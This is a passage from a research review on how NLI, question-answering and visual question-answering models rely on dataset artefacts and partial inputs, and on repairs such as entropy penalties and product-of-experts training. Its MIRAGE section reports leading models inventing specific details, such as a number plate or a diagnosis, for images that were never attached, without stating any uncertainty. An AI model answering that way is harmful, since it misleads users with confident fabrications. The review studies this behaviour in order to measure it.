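|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 0.42 | – | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.78 | – |

The other 300 examples came from δ-SNLI, a related dataset in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For these, the researchers edited the hypothesis and kept the third sentence, which contains the cue. On the ordinary δ-SNLI test set, a model given only the third sentence scored 0.65 and a model given the full input scored 0.82. On the edited examples, the full-input model scored 0.76 for one kind of edit and 0.75 for the other.

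Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models can use the context despite the artefacts. The SNLI average of 0.73 supports this, because a model that followed only the cue would have kept its old answer and been wrong. The classifier based on words and short phrases scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples.

However, their claim that the model consistently scored above 70% is not true when the label changed from neutral to entailment, where it scored 0.42 and often still predicted neutral. With only 50 examples, the true figure could be between about 0.28 and 0.56, but even the top of that range is well below the other results. The added purposes and details in neutral hypotheses are a more likely reason for the low score than a general difficulty with entailment, because the model scored 0.90 when the label changed from contradiction to entailment. These additions stay in the hypothesis and remain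 strong signs of neutrality even when the new premise confirms them.

Similarly, the model's confidence in the old label fell on most edited δ-SNLI examples but stayed high on a small group, even though the edits had made that label wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger attribute the continued high confidence to strong artefacts that override the context.

### Swapping in an unrelated premise or image

Writing new premises by hand limits the size of a study. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues replaced one part of each example with the same part of a randomly chosen example. In NLI, an unrelated premise should make almost any hypothesis neutral, so they measured how often a model changed its answer on examples it had originally labelled entailment or contradiction. They ran equivalent tests on other tasks, covering ten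 datasets in all. The table shows the range across models for some of these datasets.

| Dataset | Part replaced | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, a small two-label NLI dataset | Premise | 97.0–100 |
| MultiNLI | Premise | 46.9–81.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Passage | 97.6–99.5 |
| VQA v2 | Image | 63.6–65.1 |
| VQA v2 | Question | 89.3–89.6 |

Reliance on partial input therefore varies greatly between datasets. On MultiNLI, the models kept between 18% and 53% of their answers when the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis. The 53% came from a model that had barely learned the task. It scored 60.9% on ordinary examples, little more than the 56.4% of its hypothesis-only version. The other models changed between 64.3% and 81.8% of their answers.

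More accurate models were not necessarily more sensitive to the input. In five of the six model families, the larger version was more accurate on MultiNLI but changed its answers less often. The larger BERT, for example, changed its answer in 64.3% of cases, and the smaller one in 74.6%.

On SQuAD 2.0, the models nearly always reacted to a new passage, even though question-only baselines scored up to 98.5%. This contrast is less striking than it seems because the baselines were given unrelated passages with the correct answer inserted, so a model could often find the answer by looking for the phrase that didn't belong.

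In VQA, replacing the image changed far fewer answers than replacing the question. The paper describes this as greater attentiveness to images, but by its own definition the scores show less. Part of the difference is legitimate, because an answer such as "no" can be right for two unrelated photographs. The researchers checked 25 examples with new images by hand and found that the old answer was still correct in four. If that share is typical, a perfectly attentive model would change about 84% of its answers. Models that changed about 65% were still relying on the question too much.

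This method cannot be used on SNLI, because so many of the captions describe similar people that random pairs were neutral in only 70% of the cases checked. It also cannot detect reliance on word overlap. Two unrelated sentences share few words, so a model using that shortcut would correctly change its answer.

### How a model can use the context and still answer the fragment

These results are compatible if models combine cues with other evidence. Suppose that a model starts with a score of 0 for each label. The word "sleeping" adds 2 to the score for contradiction, and comparing the hypothesis with the premise adds 4 to whichever label the comparison supports. The softmax then gives these confidences:

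| Evidence available | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and cue both support contradiction | Contradiction | 0.995 |
| Comparison alone | Contradiction | 0.965 |
| Cue alone | Contradiction | 0.787 |
| Comparison supports entailment, cue supports contradiction | Entailment | 0.867 |

This model would pass Srikanth and Rudinger's test, because it follows the premise when the two conflict. It would also keep its answer when input reduction leaves only "sleeping", even though it would have given the same answer almost as confidently without that word. A reduced input is therefore enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show what decided the answer in the full example. The drop to 0.787 is larger than the typical drop on SNLI, so explaining many real fragments would require either a stronger cue or some overconfidence.

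*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models fall back on cues. It reports RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI hypotheses paired with uninformative premises. Accuracy was 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses, which contain known artefacts, than on hard ones, where accuracy was below chance.

If the unfamiliar input had only confused the model, its accuracy on the hard hypotheses should have been close to chance. A score below chance suggests that cues led it to wrong answers. This reliance on cues can also explain the answer to a reduced input, but only if a useful cue remains.

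### Tests on language models

Large language models can do NLI without training on a particular benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether eight of them still depend on its cues by deleting all the nouns from both sentences. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full examples − chance).

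OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on full MultiNLI examples and had an R of 70, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72.5% without nouns. Across the seven models that answer directly, R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI but only from 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Similarly, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had an R of 72 on MultiNLI and 24 on ANLI.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI during training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They based 168 of these on MultiNLI's instructions and wrote another 148 to avoid known cues. Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. Removing function words, which include many of the cues, reversed this pattern. Because both sets of examples were new, memorisation cannot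 explain either result.

The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers, and its values on MultiNLI and ANLI were much closer together, at 43 and 38. This suggests that reasoning may reduce dependence on cues, though the result comes from only 400 examples per task.

Some models also defaulted to a single label. When nouns were removed from the input, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to at least 96% of the examples in three datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for such preferences where they could, by subtracting each label's average score before choosing an answer. A language model's answer to an input with missing words may therefore reflect a preference for one label as well as a cue in the remaining words.

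In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024), 12 language models often beat guessing on multiple-choice questions when they saw only the answer choices. To find out whether this ability explained how the models ranked, Balepur and Rudinger tested them with complete inputs on 820 questions, built in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two choices but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance.

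The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. With 12 models, 0.88 means that about four of the 66 pairs changed order. So no model's rank was mainly due to the choices, but the rankings would also stay the same if every model relied on them to a similar degree.

Exposure to a benchmark's own examples seems to increase reliance on its cues. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its MultiNLI answers after a premise swap when its prompt contained no examples, but only 62.0% when it contained nine. Its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 77.4% with the nine examples. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models use differences in word frequency between the premise and hypothesis, and that fine-tuning on NLI data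 increases this reliance.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case in another task, where a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's run and identifies the step where the agent went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the faulty step because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors. Judges fine-tuned on these logs scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without that fine-tuning, scored 58.8%.

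Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not fine-tuned, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. A simple classifier that reads each step separately, and so cannot detect where the reasoning stops, also lost 9.0 points. The added text therefore made the task somewhat harder, but most of the fine-tuned judges' losses came from their dependence on the cue.

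## What repairs to the data and to the confidence reveal about the cause

Researchers can test the dataset and overconfidence explanations by training models to discount artefacts or by penalising their confidence. They have tried both, mostly to improve their models, and rarely measured confidence on reduced inputs afterwards.

### Rewarding uncertainty on fragments

Feng and colleagues used the fragments from input reduction as training material. They reduced every training example, collected all the shortest versions that the beam search found, and trained their models further to maximise

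Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃)).

The left-hand sum is ordinary maximum likelihood on normal examples x with correct answers y. The right-hand sum covers the fragments x̃, and H is the entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, and an even spread has the maximum of 1.10. Training therefore rewards the model for being unsure about fragments. The weight on this reward, λ, was small, at 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

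| Before → after | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy on full examples (%) | 77.41 → 78.03 | 85.71 → 85.72 | 61.61 → 61.54 |
| Average fragment length (words) | 2.27 → 4.97 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 2.30 → 2.87 |
| Human accuracy on fragments | 31.72 → 51.61 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 40.60 → 51.85 |
| Fragment preferred to a random one (%) | 53.7 → 62.8 | 47.6 → 55.5 | 61.6 → 61.9 |

(The human figures for SNLI are averages over the three labels.)

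The repair worked best on SQuAD. The question about Tesla and Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". People's accuracy on the fragments rose by 20 points, with no loss in the model's accuracy. On SNLI, people's accuracy rose by only two points, and for entailed hypotheses it was still 32.4%, no better than guessing.

These results mostly measure the length and sense of the reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues give the repaired models' confidence for only three examples. It was 0.52 on "spend Astor money on ?", compared with 0.91 on "did" before the repair, and 0.745 on "What color is flower?", compared with 0.918 on "flower?". In the third example, it was 0.717 on "two man dancing", slightly higher than the earlier 0.706 on "dancing". Because the fragments changed, these figures don't show how confident the repaired models are on the earlier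 fragments. The greater length of the new fragments is indirect evidence that this confidence fell, because a model that spreads its probability evenly will change its answer sooner as words disappear.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on inputs cut at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the fragments. If the models had been overconfident about short inputs in general, training on any short inputs should have helped. Perhaps their confidence on most random fragments was already low, which would leave the penalty little to correct. In that case the problem is limited to particular fragments, and overconfidence alone does not explain why it affects those fragments and not others.

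### What the penalty costs on other datasets

Longpre and colleagues applied a similar penalty to BERT from the start of its training on each question answering dataset, mixing equal numbers of normal and reduced questions. The fragments again grew longer, and people's F1 score on the SQuAD fragments rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The researchers then tested the models on 12 datasets and on Adversarial SQuAD, whose passages contain an added misleading sentence. The table shows how much the penalty changed F1.

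| Training data | Same dataset | Average over other datasets | Adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

Discouraging confidence on fragments lowered the models' scores on other datasets by 2.7 points on average, although for three of the six training sets the change could be due to chance. If the confidence came from habits specific to one dataset, discouraging it should have raised those scores. Longpre and colleagues take the drop as further support for the third explanation.

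The paper's transfer results don't fit this reading neatly. The penalty did the most harm to the model trained on SearchQA, yet SearchQA's fragments were the least useful to BERT models trained on other datasets, closing only about 28% of the gap between random fragments and full questions, compared with 46.6% overall. The penalty may instead have made the models less decisive about any unfamiliar question. The paper does not report the models' confidence on fragments after training, which would help to show whether that happened.

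### Teaching models to reject bad input

Some researchers have given models a way to decline to answer. Gupta and colleagues damaged inputs in nine ways, including shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically, and deleting the less important half. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI gave the same answer for 79% of hypotheses after their words were sorted alphabetically, with an average confidence of about 95%.

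Three standard methods for improving calibration, including temperature scaling, cut the calibration error on MultiNLI from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But the share of answers that stayed the same when the input was damaged fell by no more than two points. Better calibration on complete examples therefore barely changed how the models handled damaged ones.

Three other repairs target the damaged inputs. One rejects any input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Another adds an entropy penalty on damaged inputs during training and then applies a threshold. The last adds a fourth label, "invalid", and trains the model to use it.

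| Repair | SNLI accuracy (%) | Damaged SNLI inputs rejected (%) | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Damaged MultiNLI inputs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.87 | – | 87.31 | – |
| Threshold alone | 88.01 | 54.68 | 83.40 | 57.95 |
| Entropy penalty and threshold | 89.65 | 93.54 | 86.11 | 89.22 |
| "Invalid" label | 90.88 | 98.41 | 85.44 | 97.10 |

With the entropy penalty, the models kept their answers on only 35% of damaged inputs, close to the one third expected by chance in NLI. Gupta and colleagues also found that confidence dropped considerably after this repair. Of all the repairs to text models, this one comes closest to supplying the missing measurement, since deleting half the words resembles input reduction. But deleting half a hypothesis usually leaves more than one or two words, and the models had been trained on the same kinds of damage.

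How well a model rejects invalid inputs depends on the kind it was trained on. A model that learned the "invalid" label from shuffled text rejected 99.6% of shuffled inputs but only 32.9% of inputs with words deleted. Another, trained on hypotheses that were alphabetically sorted copies of the premise, rejected nearly all inputs of that kind but only 0.7% of inputs with words deleted. These models had learned to recognise a particular kind of damage, an artefact of how the researchers made the invalid examples, rather than to notice missing information.

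Confidence on scrambled text may be justified. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled MultiNLI examples, it reached about 97% of the normal model's accuracy on sentences in the correct order. People labelled damaged examples correctly 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact ones. So the words alone contain a good deal of evidence that people can't easily use, and training a model to reject scrambled text teaches it to ignore that evidence.

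SQuAD 2.0 adds complete questions that the passage cannot answer, and Feng and colleagues mention it as a benchmark that requires models to handle uncertainty. Sen and Saffari's scores for BERT suggest that training on such questions does little to stop a model from answering fragments. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's public development set have no answer, so BERT's score of 22.8 with only the first word of each question means that it answered more than half of the unanswerable ones. It scored much higher with no question, apparently because it had learned to decline an empty question but not the single word "What". The scores don't measure BERT's confidence, and no study seems to have compared confidence on reduced questions before and after training on SQuAD 2.0.

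### Ensembles and hidden pixels

Carter and colleagues measured confidence on fragments more directly, but only for images. They found the smallest set of pixels on which a classifier still reached a given confidence, such as 99%, and looked for ways to make that set larger.

One repair was to average the scores of several networks. Suppose that, given a few pixels, one of five networks scores "ship" 5 points above the only other class, and the other four score the two classes equally. The first network alone would be 99.3% confident. The average lead is 1 point, so the ensemble is 73% confident and needs more pixels to reach high confidence. In the experiments, ensembles needed more pixels than single networks and were also more accurate. Five ResNet18 networks together reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for one.

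The other way was input dropout, which hides a random fifth of the pixels in both training and testing. It also increased the number of pixels needed. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one percentage point on normal images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with blur, noise or other corruptions.

Carter and colleagues still blame patterns in the training data, and write that neither method is a substitute for better data. But an ensemble learns from the same data as its members, so its lower confidence shows that part of each member's confidence came from that network's own peculiarities. Averaging might lower confidence less in NLI, because different networks usually agree about reduced examples. No study seems to have tested ensembles on reduced questions or hypotheses.

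### Discounting what the question or hypothesis gives away

The most direct repair to VQA's data is the balanced dataset, VQA v2. Researchers could train the same model on the original and balanced versions and compare its confidence on the same reduced questions, but no study seems to have done so. Most later work keeps the data unchanged and changes how much a model learns from the artefacts in it.

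Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a method called a product of experts. It has three steps:

1. Train a "bias-only" model that can use nothing but the suspected artefact, such as the opening words of the question.
2. Train the main model on complete examples, but calculate its loss from the product of the two models' probabilities. Only the main model changes in this step.
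3. Discard the bias-only model and test the main model alone.

If the main model gives answer k the probability p_k and the bias-only model gives it b_k, the combined probability is

p̂_k = p_k b_k / Σ_j p_j b_j.

Suppose there are only two labels, contradiction and entailment, and 80% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions. For these hypotheses, the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and entailment 0.2. If the main model gives each label 0.5, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after division by their sum. The combined prediction already matches the label proportions in the data, with an average loss of 0.50.

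If the main model also learns to give contradiction a probability of 0.8 whenever "sleeping" appears, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, so the combined confidence in contradiction is 0.94. That is too high for a word that signals contradiction correctly 80% of the time, and the average loss rises to 0.62. Training therefore pushes the main model back towards giving the two labels equal probability.

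To lower the loss further, the main model has to use the premise. If the correct label is entailment, it has to outweigh the bias-only model, so it must assign entailment a probability of 0.973 for the combined probability to reach 0.9. When the main model is used alone, it should then have little confidence in an answer to "sleeping", which makes the method a good test of the dataset explanation.

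*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a repair for artefacts that nobody has identified. A weak model trains normally and learns the easiest patterns, and the main model then trains in combination with it.

The formula assumes that the artefact and the rest of the example are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues added code words to MultiNLI to test what happens when this assumption fails. A word at the start of the hypothesis usually indicated the label, and a second word at the end showed whether the first was reliable. When the first word was unreliable, an unbiased model would give the indicated label a probability of 33% on average, but the product-of-experts model gave it 22.5% because it had learned to subtract the bias-only model's prediction. Low confidence after this repair can therefore be the result of overcorrection.

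In the learned weighting, the main model sets how much weight the bias-only model gets on each example. A second version adds a penalty to stop that weight from shrinking to zero. On VQA-CP, where the usual answers differ between training and test, the untreated model scored 39.18%, the plain product of the two models' predictions 39.93%, the learned weighting 48.69%, and the version with the penalty 52.05%. The strength of the penalty was chosen using the test set, so the last figure is too favourable. In NLI, the plain product raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set for the word-overlap shortcut, from 62.4% to 67.9%, but lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 1.3 points.

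*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) used a question-only branch during training to reduce the influence of examples that a model can answer from the question alone. The method beat the best earlier result on VQA-CP by 5.94 points.

A recent study of SNLI is harder to interpret. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew reports that the method reduced ELECTRA-Small's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy fell only from 89.30% to 89.10%. The paper's formula gives less weight to examples on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title implies.

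The paper also gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.80%. The higher figure cannot be right if all the figures come from the same test examples, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of them. The lower figure is possible, but Román Jaimes reached 61.6% with the same type of network, so Mathew's bias model probably missed many of SNLI's artefacts.

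None of these studies reports running input reduction on the repaired model. They measure accuracy, or agreement with a biased model, so they do not show whether confidence on "sleeping" or "flower?" fell.

### Gains from reversing the usual answers

The accuracy gains in VQA are also doubtful evidence that models had stopped relying on language priors. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answers in VQA-CP's test set are roughly the reverse of those in its training set. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually right in the test set.

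They tested this weakness with deliberately useless methods. One ignores the image and guesses at random, but favours answers that were rare in training for that type of question. Another uses a normal VQA model but excludes its top-ranked answer. They also set aside 8,000 training examples to see how each method does when the usual answers are the same as in training.

| Method | Test, yes/no (%) | Test, number (%) | Test, other (%) | Test, all (%) | Held-out training examples, all (%) |
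|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Reversed random guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| Normal model, top answer forbidden | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| Penalty with random images | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
| Same penalty, stronger | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

Reversed guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Most of the published methods' gains also came from these questions. For example, the learned weighting from Clark and colleagues scored 72.78% on yes/no questions, about 30 points above the normal model, but 45.58% on "other" questions, a gain of less than two points.

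The penalty in the last two rows pairs each question with a random image and lowers the probability of the original answer. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) used essentially the same penalty in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering* and raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 41.53% to 57.59%. They argue that the penalty forces the model to use the image.

A model can satisfy this penalty more simply. If "yes" is correct for 90% of the training questions of some type, the average probability of the original answer with a random image is 0.9 × P(yes) + 0.1 × P(no), which is lowest when P(yes) is zero. The penalty therefore favours a confident "no", whereas an entropy penalty would favour an even split. A confident "no" is usually correct on VQA-CP, but the penalty could be replacing one unfounded answer with another instead of repairing overconfidence.

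Many researchers check for side effects by retraining on the balanced VQA v2 dataset, as Zhu and colleagues did, finding a small gain. Teney and colleagues object that this tests a different model. Balanced data has much less of a prior to reverse, so the damage hardly shows. With the stronger penalty, scores on their held-out examples fell by more than ten points. With the weaker one, scores rose by two points on "other" questions but fell by about two on held-out questions of that kind, so they think some of the improvement may be real.

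*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train models to use the parts of the image that people consider relevant. Their published scores on VQA-CP were 46.7% and 49.5%, compared with 40.1% for an untreated model. When the researchers replaced the relevant regions with random ones, accuracy still improved, even if the regions changed in every pass through the training data. They attribute the gains to regularisation, a general restraint on how closely a model fits its training data, and propose a simple regulariser that needs no image regions. A method can evidently improve a score meant to detect language priors without teaching the model to use the relevant parts of the image.

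### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

Even a measured drop in confidence would leave the cause open, because a penalty on confidence works on artefacts too. Take an NLI model that is 80% confident about two one-word hypotheses. For "sleeping", the training data fully justify this figure. For "the", they justify only one third. In the ideal case, each repair would have these effects:

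| Fragment | Source of the confidence | Before | After an entropy penalty | After a product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping" | Artefact | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "the" | Overconfidence | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The entropy penalty removes both kinds of confidence, so its success on SQuAD is compatible with either explanation. It may even reduce a model's reliance on artefacts, since penalising confidence on "sleeping" alone encourages the model to learn from "sleeping" together with the premise. A product of experts can distinguish the two explanations only if researchers report confidence separately for fragments with and without artefacts, because average confidence over all fragments would fall in any dataset where some of them contain an artefact.

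Real repairs are also less precise than ideal ones. A bias-only model discounts only the patterns it can represent, so one trained only on hypotheses would miss cues that combine "crying" with "camera" in the premise. Any confidence left after the repair might come from such a cue rather than from overconfidence.

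## Where the priors come from in models not trained on the benchmark

Early VQA models learned from a benchmark's training questions that plates are usually white, and were then tested on the same benchmark. Current vision-language models learn mostly from huge collections of web text and images, and researchers usually test them without further training on the benchmark. Yet these models also answer many image questions correctly without the image. The correct answers could come from general knowledge, test questions that leaked into the training data, or cues in the wording of questions and answer options. A model may also process a question as if an image were attached. This wouldn't help it find the right answer, but it could explain why the model answers at all and why it sounds sure.

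### Descriptions of missing images

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) gave models 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", with no image attached. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them.

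The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342". Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than direct access to the models, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this difference. The models therefore seem to depend partly on signs in the text that an image is present.

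The judge assessed confident wording, which may not match the probability that a model assigns to its answer. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image. Its answers varied from run to run but leaned towards serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. A model that gives many different diagnoses to the same question cannot have a high overall probability for each of them, even if every response sounds certain.

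### How much accuracy remains above chance

The same researchers tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or videos. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks told the models to select exactly one answer, so answering was not in itself a sign of a mirage. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average.

This ratio does not subtract chance. A model that scores 70% on yes/no questions with images, and 50% by guessing at random without them, keeps 71% of its accuracy. A fairer measure is the share of the model's advantage over chance that remains. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis scored models this way on NLI examples without nouns.

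The correction depends on the number of answer options. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made MMMU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, from MMMU by removing questions that text-only models could answer and raising the usual number of options from four to ten. They also kept a four-option version for comparison. Random guessing scores 24.9% with four options and 12.8% with ten.

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images. That is 63% of its normal score of 76.0%. Asadi and colleagues say the questions have four options, in which case GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its advantage over guessing. With ten options, it would have kept 56%.

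The next table applies the same correction to the three models and three benchmarks for which *MIRAGE* gives exact counts. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, four options | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63% → 45% | 71% → 55% | 67% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 57% | 71% → 55% | 75% → 64% |
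| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% → 35% | 47% → 22% | 49% → 31% |

(The first figure in each cell is the share of accuracy kept without images, and the second is the share after subtracting chance, taken as 24.9%, 22.0% and 20.0%.)

The corrected figures are still large for the first two models. Gemini 3 Pro depended much less on the text, and even its uncorrected shares are well below the 70–80% average. That average also includes VQA-RAD, a set of yes/no questions about medical scans, where random guessing would retain a large share of any model's score.

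*MIRAGE* also reports that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. After correcting for chance, this no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on four-option MMMU-Pro, where it scores 23.0 points above chance without images and gains another 28.1 with them.

Even 45% may be too high, because the two accuracies may come from different formats. *MIRAGE* calls the normal scores "reported" accuracies. MMMU-Pro's official score is the average of the ten-option version and a version in which the question itself appears inside a screenshot or photo. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) uses that average. The four-option version is much easier, and in Yue and colleagues' tests GPT-4o scored 64.7% on it, compared with an official average of about 52%. If GPT-5.1 would score 85% on the four-option version with images, it kept only 38% of its advantage over guessing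 without them.

Scores with images have risen since. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% on MMMU-Pro. Vals AI, another testing company, uses the four-option format and reports that the leading models score slightly higher than the best human experts, who scored 88.6%. No study seems to have reported accuracy without images for models this recent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better use of images.

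### What happens when researchers delete the answerable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning benchmarks. They run several models without images, delete every question that at least one of them answers correctly, and compare the models with images on the remaining questions. With three models, this removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro.

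Many of these deletions would occur even if the text contained no clues to the answers. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be correct on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. With four options, the figure is 58%. The share deleted therefore overstates the share of questions a model can answer from the text.

The filter also changes what the remaining questions measure. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and below the 22.0% that MicroVQA reports for random answers. A model that merely lacked visual skill should score close to chance. But the filter keeps only questions on which each model's blind answer was wrong, so a model that repeats its blind answer after seeing the image will be wrong again. The below-chance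 score suggests that GPT-5.1 often did this.

B-Clean deletes questions on which the prior happens to be right, including some that the model would have answered properly by looking at the image. Relying on the prior therefore hurts a model's score, much as it does in VQA-CP, where the usual answers change between training and test. Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

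The MMMU-Pro results add to the doubts about format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on the full benchmark and 68.2% after cleaning, even though cleaning removed all 858 questions that it could answer without the image. Removing so many easy questions should have lowered its score, unless the full benchmark was in a harder format.

### Knowledge, wording and leaks

Yue and colleagues give an example of an answer based on general knowledge. A question in MMMU asks for the five labelled stages in a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, wrote that it could not see the image and chose the option with the stages in their standard order. This required only the assumption that the diagram's labels followed the same order. The example fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that GPT-4o's success on MMMU without the images seems to come mostly from general knowledge.

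The wording of the options can give away even more. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) asked biologists to write questions with detailed answers, then used a language model to make them multiple-choice. GPT-4o scored 93% on the first drafts without the images, although most questions clearly required them. Many wrong options were implausible to anyone who knew some biology, or vaguer than the correct one.

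They first rewrote the questions to follow the rules for medical exams. Then one model answered each question and explained how, and another rewrote the question and its wrong options to block any shortcut. This second stage lowered accuracy with images from 79.7% to 46.8% for GPT-4o and from 81.6% to 52.8% for OpenAI's o1, which had no part in the rewriting. Options written by a language model can therefore reveal the answer, much as the hypotheses written by SNLI's crowd workers did. GPT-5.1, tested later, still scored 43.8% without images on the finished benchmark, twice the chance rate, but it is unclear from that score whether the above-chance accuracy comes from knowledge, remaining cues or leaked questions.

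There is less evidence that test questions leaked into the training data, though they could have, since all these benchmarks are public. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the dataset. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the datasets' patterns, partly from leaked test questions. The name could help a model recall either a specific answer or the general style of the correct options. Testing models on new questions in the same style would help to distinguish the two. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this for NLI in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), with new examples based on MultiNLI's instructions.

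In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model on the benchmark itself, using 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a held-out test set, without any X-rays, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

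This model is a partial-input baseline, like the question-only networks of 2015. It shows that ReXVQA's questions contain strong cues, but not that a general model has learned them. Unlike this model, the radiologists had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, so their lower score does not mean that the model interprets chest X-rays better.

### Whether models behave as if they had an image

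If a model only used the text to pick the most likely answer, it should do just as well when told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-5.1's prompt saying that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the original prompt in 23 of 30 subjects and with the guessing prompt in five.

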